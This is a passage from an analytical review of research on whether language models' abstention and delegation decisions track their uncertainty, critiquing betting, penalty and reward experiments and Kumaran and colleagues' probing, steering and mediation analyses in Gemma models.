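| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | 70% |

Kumaran and colleagues' description of DeepSeek as close to the ideal holds only for the hardest questions. On a question of average difficulty, the model answered too readily, and its decisions changed more gradually with the threshold than any other's.

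They also interpret GPT-4o's weight of 1.80 to mean that it weighted its own confidence nearly twice as heavily as the threshold. But the weight depends on how researchers measure confidence. Temperature scaling pulls GPT-4o's confidence values closer together. If the model's internal estimates varied more widely than these calibrated values, a one-point difference in calibrated confidence would correspond to a difference of more than one point in the estimates. The weight would then exceed 1 even if the model compared its estimates with the threshold correctly.

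With the original prompt, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about 34% above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of these produced more than 80% abstention, and they used the one that produced 100%. Choosing the prompt this way favours a strong threshold effect, so the result shows how Gemma 3 can respond to suitable wording, not how it usually responds. With the new prompt, the threshold accounted for most of the regression's fit, and adding confidence raised pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368.

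### Abstention as obedience

GPT-4o may have abstained so often in the free-abstention phase because the prompt urged caution and falsely suggested that some questions had no correct option. The 56.6% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often it would abstain without such encouragement. The prompt explains less about which questions it abstained on. To abstain selectively, a model needs some way to tell clear answers from unclear ones, and GPT-4o's choices were related to its token confidence.

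The threshold phase addresses part of this objection, because its prompt contained neither the false warning nor the advice to play safe. Confidence from the first run still predicted abstention in all four models. GPT-4o also did not simply follow its instructions. At a threshold of 0 it should have answered nearly everything, but the fitted rule implies it would abstain on about 42% of questions where its confidence was 60%.

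However, the threshold prompt is an instruction to consult one's confidence, so it can show that a model is able to use its uncertainty when asked, but not that it would do so without the instruction. It also doesn't establish that the model compares its confidence with the threshold. A higher number in the prompt might raise the logit of "5" equally on every question, while response competition, which also affected "T" in the Delegate Game, makes "5" more likely to be chosen when the answers' logits are close together. These effects would produce much the same logistic curve without any comparison.

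In his later study, Kumaran showed each model its earlier answer and asked only whether to commit to it or abstain, so abstention no longer competed with the individual answers. On both question sets, four models without reasoning abstained 3 to 22 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Following a general instruction to be cautious would not by itself produce this difference, but recognising difficult types of question could produce part of it.

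### Bets, searches and challenges

Comparing a model's decisions with its stated confidence is a different test from comparing them with its token confidence. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.55, states a confidence of 90%, and then abstains. Its decision is consistent with its output uncertainty but not with its stated confidence. GPT-4o's stated confidence and calibrated token confidence correlate at only 0.32, so a decision signal that tracked one perfectly would track the other poorly. Kumaran and colleagues found that each measure helped predict abstention after controlling for the other.

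*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models acted on the confidence elicited from them. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small.

The first experiment used forecasting questions from the website Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. Each model gave its confidence that an event would happen. It then received a market probability and decided how to bet up to $100. Its instructions were to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money, and to bet in line with its beliefs.

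Suppose a model has $100 and assigns an event a 60% probability, while the market probability is 25%. The model should bet on "Yes" whether it is maximising its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money, but the amount differs. To maximise expected money, it should bet all $100. To maximise the expected logarithm, it should bet a share (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money, where p is its own probability and m is the market's. Here that is 0.35/0.75 of the $100, or about $47.

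No model chose the correct side more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time. In a simpler version of the task, where the event was a fair coin toss, every model except Gemma always chose the correct side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount.

Learning from the market price would not explain these mistakes. A model that lowered its estimate from 60% towards the market's 25% would bet less, but "Yes" would remain the correct side until the estimate reached 25%. Some of the mistakes might come from betting on whichever outcome the model rates as more likely. If a model's estimate is 70% and the market price is 90%, it should bet on "No" because "Yes" costs too much, but a model with this habit would bet on "Yes". The coin toss could not reveal the habit, since neither side of a fair coin is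 more likely.

Each model also tended to choose the same side under both goals, with a correlation of about 90%. The bets were therefore not random, but many of them depended on something other than the elicited confidence.

In the second experiment, models could answer trivia questions themselves or call a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and instructed models to use it only if unsure. Pal and colleagues did not assume a particular threshold for being unsure. They used Spearman's correlation to measure whether models searched less often as their confidence rose. The correlations were mostly positive but moderate, and were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's logit-based confidence. Some models also failed to search when their confidence was close to zero, which is a clearer failure than a weak correlation because the tool was always right.

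The third experiment tested whether models defended their answers when a user said the answers were wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, mostly keeping answers they were confident in and changing the others. The Gemini models did no better than the small open models. GPT-4o had done poorly at betting, which suggests that acting on one's confidence is not a single skill.

Pal and colleagues conclude that good calibration does not ensure consistent action. Across their experiments, the average correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency was 0.17. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

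Pal and colleagues usually measured logit-based confidence by asking whether the model's answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", much like P(True). This also differs from the option distribution. Confidence based on repeated sampling is closer to output uncertainty because it reflects how often the model gives each answer. Sampling had the highest average consistency, at 0.61, against 0.47 for logits and 0.36 for stated confidence. But these averages cover different experiments. Sampling was used only in the user challenges and only with open models, while stated confidence covered the bets and searches. The ranking is therefore not evidence that actions follow output uncertainty more closely than they follow stated confidence.

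They acknowledge that their measures may all fail to capture the belief on which a model acts. They suggest that a model may not use one fixed confidence for every decision.

### Penalties for wrong answers

If abstention reflects a judgement about risk, it should become more common as errors become more costly. Suppose that a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b points and abstaining earns c points. A model whose chance of being right is p should answer when pa − (1 − p)b is greater than c, or

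p > (b + c) / (a + b)

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) put such a scoring rule in the prompt. Two of their main settings gave 1 point for a right answer and took away 8 or 4 for a wrong one. The other two gave 4 or 8 points and took away 1. Refusing scored zero, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 89%, 80%, 20% or 11%, respectively. On four-option questions, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so under the last two rules a model should never refuse.

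*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer much more widely, from 0.1 to 100 points. A right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned nothing. Under this scoring, answering is better than abstaining only when confidence is above 50% at a penalty of 1, 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100. The questions came from school mathematics, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions.

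The penalty had almost no effect on how often models abstained. Their stated confidence also changed little, so a rise in confidence does not explain why they kept answering. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with points scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched stated confidence | Score from own decisions | Score if decisions followed stated confidence |
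|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The share of decisions that match stated confidence is a poor measure of judgement, because overconfidence can raise it. A model that always answered and always stated 100% confidence would match every time. Following stated confidence improved every model's score, but abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better still. Much of the improvement could therefore come from abstaining more often rather than from choosing the right questions to abstain on.

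The study's most secure result is that penalties barely affect abstention, and this result does not depend on any measure of confidence. The models' decisions could still track output uncertainty, because a model could abstain on its most uncertain questions under every penalty without ever changing its threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues recognise that a model's internal probability may match its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

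Their result seems to conflict with the threshold phase of Kumaran and colleagues' study, but that phase gave the model the required confidence directly. With the penalty prompt, the model had to work out the threshold itself, such as 91% for a penalty of 10. The studies also used different models and questions, and only one offered an oracle. Testing the same models with both prompts would show whether the difficulty lies in converting a penalty into a threshold.

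### Rewards for abstaining

I-CALM, a prompting method from Zong and colleagues, adds a reward for abstaining. The prompt has the model state its confidence, gives the payoff for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The standard payoffs are 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 70%.

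Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each abstention, which let them estimate whether the model would have been right. They scored decisions by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. The score is 0 if abstention is unrelated to correctness and 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones. GPT-5 mini scored 0.44 on PopQA with the full prompt. Removing the principles lowered the score to 0.38, removing the payoffs to 0.33, and removing the request for confidence to 0.30. The model answered 56% of the questions with the full prompt and 25% without the request for confidence.

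The payoffs changed the model's decisions, but not in the way their values would require. In a test of extreme payoffs, the published error rates imply that it answered the following shares of questions.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
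| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 43% |

Making the penalty for errors 100 times as large had no visible effect, in line with Wang, Zhou and colleagues' results. Raising the reward for abstaining had a larger effect, but GPT-5 mini still answered 43% of the questions when abstaining earned 40 times the reward for a correct answer. A higher reward seems to make the model abstain more in general, without leading it to calculate which choice has the higher expected reward.

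Zong and colleagues also compared the models' own decisions with two fixed rules that answered the same share of questions. One rule withheld the answers with the lowest stated confidence, and the other withheld those with the lowest token probability. The table uses the same score as before.

| Model | Lowest stated confidence withheld | Lowest token probability withheld | Model's own decisions |
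|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | Not available | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.33 | Not available | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

GPT-5 mini would have done slightly better by following its stated confidence. The other two models did better by departing from theirs, so a decision that doesn't match a model's stated confidence is not always a mistake. Llama's decisions also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its token probabilities did.

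Part of Llama's advantage may come from how the test works. The published rates imply that about 73% of its answers were wrong under I-CALM, counting the best guesses it gave after replying "I don't know", compared with 69% when it simply answered the questions. If replying "I don't know" first made its best guesses worse, some abstentions would look justified even though Llama would have answered correctly if it had simply been asked the question.

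## Probes and interventions inside the model

Experiments on behaviour alone can't show whether a model abstains because of its uncertainty or because of something that merely accompanies it. With an open model, researchers can also examine and change its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted on some questions to predict a quantity such as stated confidence and then tested on others. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that quantity, but not that the model uses this information. Researchers test for use with activation steering, in which they add a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

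Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led all the probing and steering experiments described here, and most of them use Google DeepMind's own Gemma models, so replication by another group would be especially valuable.

### Just before the answer

Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the prompt, after a SimpleQA question and its four options but before the model answered. The prompt did not let the model abstain. Activations at layer 37 explained 58% of the variance in calibrated token confidence and 39% in the confidence that the model stated in a separate run.

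The 58% is less informative than it seems, because the network computes its answer probabilities from the final activations at this position, so those activations must contain all the information about token confidence. The figure measures only how much of that information a weighted sum can recover. The result for stated confidence is more interesting because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

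The two predictions were largely independent. The activations explained 27 percentage points of the variance in stated confidence beyond what token confidence explained, and 45 points of the variance in token confidence beyond what stated confidence explained. Noise in the model's replies therefore doesn't fully explain the weak correlation between the two measures, because much of the difference between them can be predicted from the model's activations before it answers.

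Surface cues in the question do not seem to explain this. At the last token of the question, before the options, the probes explained almost none of the variance in either measure. The options could still provide cues, for instance when only one is a plausible name.

The same activations predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62 for calibrated token confidence. There was therefore no evidence that Gemma 3 had a hidden estimate of whether it was right that was more accurate than its token confidence.

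### Just after the answer

Kumaran later probed the position immediately after the answer, before the model had received an offer to abstain. He trained one probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would later withhold it. The table compares their AUROCs with those of a statistical model that combined token confidence with both forms of stated confidence.

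| Prediction | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Later abstention, from activations | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Later abstention, from confidence measures | 0.65 | about 0.82 |
| Correctness, from activations | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Correctness, from confidence measures | 0.59 | about 0.66 |

In Gemma 3, token confidence and stated confidence were both related to abstention, but they left unexplained most of the difference between the answers the model would withhold and those it would give. Abstention evidently depends heavily on other factors.

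The prompt design partly explains the probe's AUROC of 0.94 for predicting a later decision. The abstention prompt repeats the question, the options and the answer, then adds instructions that are the same every time. At temperature 0, any difference in the decision between questions must therefore come from text that the model has already processed when the probe reads its activations. The result shows that a weighted sum of activations at a single position can recover this information, but not that the model has already decided, because the later instructions may be what turns the information into a decision. A lower score for predicting correctness is to be expected, since correctness also depends on facts that the model may not know.

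Kumaran reports that Gemma 4's activations fall into two groups along the abstention probe's direction. The smaller group contains 15.7% of the questions, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. He takes this as evidence of a nearly categorical signal for whether to commit to an answer. However, he fitted the direction to separate these two groups, so some of the separation results from the fitting.

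He also found that the directions for correctness and abstention were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. This is weak evidence that the model represents them separately, because even two random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Abstention was also only weakly related to correctness in the model's answers, since Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones.

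At the end of the question, before the options or the answer, the abstention probe for Gemma 4 already reached 0.68, while the correctness probe reached only 0.53, close to chance. Some of the model's abstention therefore depends on the question itself, which is consistent with the model relying on surface cues.

### How stated confidence forms

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might assess its answer while giving it and retrieve that assessment later. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities for verbal confidence in Gemma 3, mainly on trivia questions with short free-text answers. They focused on the line break after the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations there cannot reflect a later request for confidence.

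Steering at the line break raised or lowered stated confidence, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model retrieves an earlier assessment.

The researchers swapped activations between questions to test whether those at the line break represented confidence or just the content of the answer. They took the line-break activations from a question with low stated confidence and inserted them into the run for a question with high stated confidence. Confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts.

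Kumaran and colleagues also blocked attention, the mechanism by which one position takes in information from earlier ones. With a short prompt asking for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the rating position to the line break changed up to about 21% of replies. Blocking its attention to either a neighbouring control position or the question and answer changed about 10%. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect. They suggest that the information took other routes through the many intervening tokens.

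The result most relevant to output uncertainty comes from the position just before the answer, where the network computes the first answer token's probabilities. Steering or disrupting the activations there did not affect stated confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. (Another analysis in the paper gives about 75% for the line break.) Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is a separate evaluation of the answer, in line with the second-order account of human confidence.

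That conclusion may not apply fully to multiple-choice questions. Their prompts already contain every option, whereas in a free-text task the model has no candidate answer to evaluate until it begins to write one. This could explain why activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variance in stated confidence on SimpleQA but only about 20% on the trivia questions. Intervening at that position might therefore change stated confidence on multiple-choice questions.

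### Steering abstention in Gemma 3

To find out whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector from runs in which Gemma 3 could abstain by replying "5". For each question that it answered correctly, they calculated a margin:

m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

where C₁ to C₄ are the calibrated probabilities of the answers and C₅ is that of abstaining. They selected 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, balancing the position of the chosen answer so that the vector would not simply favour one digit. The steering vector was the average activation for the high-margin questions minus the average for the low-margin ones, taken at the last token of the prompt.

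They then ran the model on 500 other questions. Adding the vector should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. The largest change was 6% of the typical length of the activation vector at that layer. The effect was strongest at layer 31, and the main results are averages over layers 30 to 40.

Abstention was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Across this range, accuracy on the questions answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

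The small fall in accuracy means that steering was not very selective. Out of 500 questions, these figures correspond to about 99 right answers from 168 attempts under low-confidence steering, and 250 from 465 under high-confidence steering. The additional 297 or so attempts produced about 151 right answers, an accuracy of 51%, so the answers the model withheld under low-confidence steering were nearly as accurate as those it gave.

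Ranking the questions by token confidence would probably have selected correctly answered questions better than steering did. With an AUROC of 0.62, an overall accuracy of 55% and roughly bell-shaped distributions, the most confident third of Gemma 3's answers should be about 66% correct, and the most confident 93% about 57% correct. Steering produced a smaller difference than these 9 points, so it did more than move a threshold on token confidence. It may also have changed the model's tendency to abstain on all kinds of questions.

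### The mediation analysis

Steering could reduce abstention by making the model more confident in its answers or more willing to answer at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate these routes. The method estimates how much steering changes an intermediate quantity, the mediator, and how much the mediator changes the outcome. Multiplying the two estimates gives the effect through that route.

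Their main mediator was the change in the margin between the best answer and abstaining, which they call confidence redistribution. Each unit of steering strength raised the margin by about 0.107. In the fitted model, each increase of 1 in the margin lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The effect through this route is therefore

0.107 × (−5.15) ≈ −0.55

per unit of steering, compared with a total effect of −0.82. Dividing the first by the second gives the published share of 67.1%.

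The other mediator was policy change, measured as the change steering caused in the predicted chance of abstaining at a fixed level of confidence in the best answer. It accounted for −0.22, or 26.2% of the total effect. A direct effect of −0.32 did not pass through either mediator.

Together, the two mediators account for 93.3% of the total effect, according to Kumaran and colleagues. The direct effect is 39% of the total, much more than the 6.7% that subtracting 93.3% from 100% would give, so the three parts add up to 132%. Kumaran and colleagues explain that effects in a logistic model need not sum to the total.

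### How much of the result is built in

A bigger problem is that the main mediator is almost the same thing as the outcome. The analysis measures how far changes in the margin explain changes in abstention, but at temperature 0 the model abstains whenever the margin is negative, meaning that "5" is more probable than every answer.

Without steering, the average probability was 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining. On a question with these values, the margin is 0.12 and the model answers. If steering lowers the best answer to 0.30 and raises the abstain option, "5", to 0.32, the margin becomes −0.02 and the model abstains. Given a question's original margin, the mediator determines the decision. The estimated share probably falls short of 100% partly because questions start with different margins, which the regression does not include.

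When the researchers controlled for question difficulty, the share rose to 71.0%. This control addresses the possibility that easy questions respond differently to steering, but not the overlap between mediator and outcome. The researchers also found that confidence in the best answer rose as confidence in abstaining fell, with a correlation of −0.89. This finding has a similar weakness, because the five probabilities add up to one and an increase in one tends to reduce the others.

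The steering vector has the same problem to a lesser degree. In the high-margin group, confidence in the best answer averaged 0.64 and the probability of abstaining averaged 0.12, a margin of 0.52. In the low-margin group, they averaged 0.29 and 0.27, a margin of 0.02. The margins differ by 0.50, of which 0.35 comes from confidence in the best answer and 0.15 from the probability of abstaining. The vector therefore mostly captures a difference in answer confidence, but it probably also includes some tendency to output "5". Adding or subtracting that part would change how often the model abstains even if the model did not use its uncertainty.

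Kumaran and colleagues built the vector this way because steering vectors usually come from the same context in which researchers apply them. As a result, the vector is less closely connected to output uncertainty measured without an abstention option. The correlation between Gemma 3's confidence in its best answer under the two prompts was 0.58 on questions it went on to answer and 0.40 on those where it abstained.

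They also infer that confidence exists upstream of the output logits, because steering worked best at intermediate layers. But a tendency to abstain could form at those layers too. Steering was most effective at layer 31, and Kumaran's later probe best predicted Gemma 3's abstention at layer 32, although that probe was applied to a different position in the text.

These objections do not apply to some other findings. The vector worked on questions the researchers had not used to build it, so it was not specific to a few examples. The mediator does not involve accuracy, so the weak selectivity of steering is a real result. The probes that predicted stated and token confidence used runs with no abstention option, and the experiments on the line break after the answer measured stated confidence rather than abstention. But none of these findings shows that output uncertainty causes abstention.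 To show that, researchers would have to build the vector from activations recorded before the model could abstain.

### A direction specific to stated confidence

Kumaran built such vectors in Gemma 4 from activations recorded just after the answer, in a prompt that did not mention abstaining. One vector was the average activation for the 100 questions with the highest stated confidence minus the average for the 100 with the lowest. He built another the same way using token confidence. He used only correct answers and balanced the positions of the chosen options.

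The two vectors pointed in partly similar directions, with a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 at layers 31 to 40. To isolate what was specific to stated confidence, he removed the part that lay along the token-confidence vector:

s′ = s − (s · t)t

where s is the stated-confidence vector and t is the token-confidence vector rescaled to length 1. This removed 12% to 23% of the squared length of s. He made the corresponding vector for token confidence in the same way. In Gemma 3, the cosine was about 0.80 at layer 32, so the same step would have removed some 64%. He judged that too little would remain to interpret and did not attempt this test with that model.

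Kumaran added the vectors at the last token of the abstention prompt and measured the effect on 200 questions that he had not used to build them. He scaled the vectors to 12% of the length of the activation vectors, twice the highest strength in the Gemma 3 experiment. Steering towards low stated confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high stated confidence reduced it by less, which he attributes to the abstention rate already being low. The vector specific to token confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

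This is better causal evidence than the Gemma 3 experiment because the vectors were built without using the probability of abstaining. The token confidence result matters most for output uncertainty. It suggests that some internal activity related to the option distribution influences abstention, apart from what that activity shares with stated confidence. The stated confidence result fits the Gemma 3 probe results, which also showed that the two measures draw on partly different information.

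The test also has weaknesses. Kumaran chose the smallest dose that produced reliable effects, which makes a positive result more likely. Without steering, the model would have abstained on only about 30 of the 200 questions, given its starting rate of about 15%. Both steering studies used an unsteered baseline. Random vectors of the same length would provide a stricter comparison, since adding any large enough vector could disturb the decision, whatever its direction. High and low steering had opposite effects, which counts against this explanation, but the effect of high steering was small.

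Removing one vector also does not remove everything related to token confidence, because the vector captures only the average difference between questions with high and low token confidence. Other directions may carry more information about token confidence, so the part that Kumaran calls specific to stated confidence could still partly reflect output uncertainty.

### Varying the evidence instead of the activations

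Researchers can also test for cause by controlling how strongly each question favours one answer, without changing the network. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, did this with models that accept images. In one task, the model had to say which of two patches had higher contrast. The researchers made many images with the same difference in contrast but random variation in other details. With only two possible answers, the choice of uncertainty measure does not affect how the images rank.

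In Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit gap grew as the evidence became stronger. It also predicted which answers were correct among images of equal nominal difficulty. On the contrast task, the difference in contrast alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the logit gap alone with 0.907, and both together with 0.926.

The pattern of errors provided a stricter test. If a model's decision depends on the evidence plus random noise, and the logit gap reflects their sum, then the gap should be small when strong evidence still leads to an error, because the noise has usually only just outweighed the evidence. As evidence becomes stronger, the gap should grow for right answers and shrink for wrong ones. Qwen's logit gap followed this pattern in all three visual tasks.

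Kumaran and colleagues also report that, when the models could abstain, they withheld low-confidence answers almost optimally, which raised accuracy on the remaining answers nearly to its maximum. This is far better than the same lead author's results on SimpleQA, where abstaining improved accuracy only modestly. The logit gap may predict correctness better when all the evidence is in the image than when the model has to recall an obscure fact.

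The researchers control difficulty here, so question type and apparent difficulty are less plausible explanations than in the factual studies, though random details could still make some images harder for any observer. The full pattern disappeared in complex visual reasoning, although the logit gap still predicted correctness there.

### Training models to report uncertainty

Steering affects a model only while the steering is applied, but training could create a lasting link between output uncertainty and what the model says or does. Lin and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3 is early evidence that the effects of such training can carry over to new questions. However, it covered only arithmetic, and the model may have learned to recognise difficult types of problem rather than to track its output uncertainty.

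Kumaran and colleagues cite two attempts to train models to make decisions based on confidence. Self-REF, by Chuang and others (2024), teaches a model to produce special tokens that express its confidence. Tjandra and others (2024) used semantic entropy to decide when a model should learn to abstain. The second approach is more relevant to output uncertainty, because semantic entropy measures the spread of the model's own answers.

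Kumaran and colleagues object that such training leaves open whether a model uses an internal signal or relies on patterns that correlated with the training labels. For example, if questions about minor awards usually had high semantic entropy during training, a model could learn to abstain on minor awards in general, even those it knew well. Testing the model on new topics would help distinguish these possibilities, as would checking whether it abstains more often on questions with higher entropy within the same topic.

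Training a model to report its confidence more accurately may not improve its decisions to defer. The training might change only the last step, in which the model turns its internal state into a number, without changing abstention. But in Gemma 4, a direction derived from stated confidence also affected abstention, which gives some reason to think that training confidence reports could change abstention too. Kumaran suggests that training should target the state just after the answer, which he thinks both behaviours draw on, and tie that state more closely to correctness.

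A direct test would measure how well a model's decisions to delegate or abstain track its output uncertainty on new questions, before and after training it only to state its confidence. It would also need to measure the option distribution both times, because training can change it. Otherwise, closer agreement could mean either that the model had become better at reporting its uncertainty or that its uncertainty had moved towards what it already reported.
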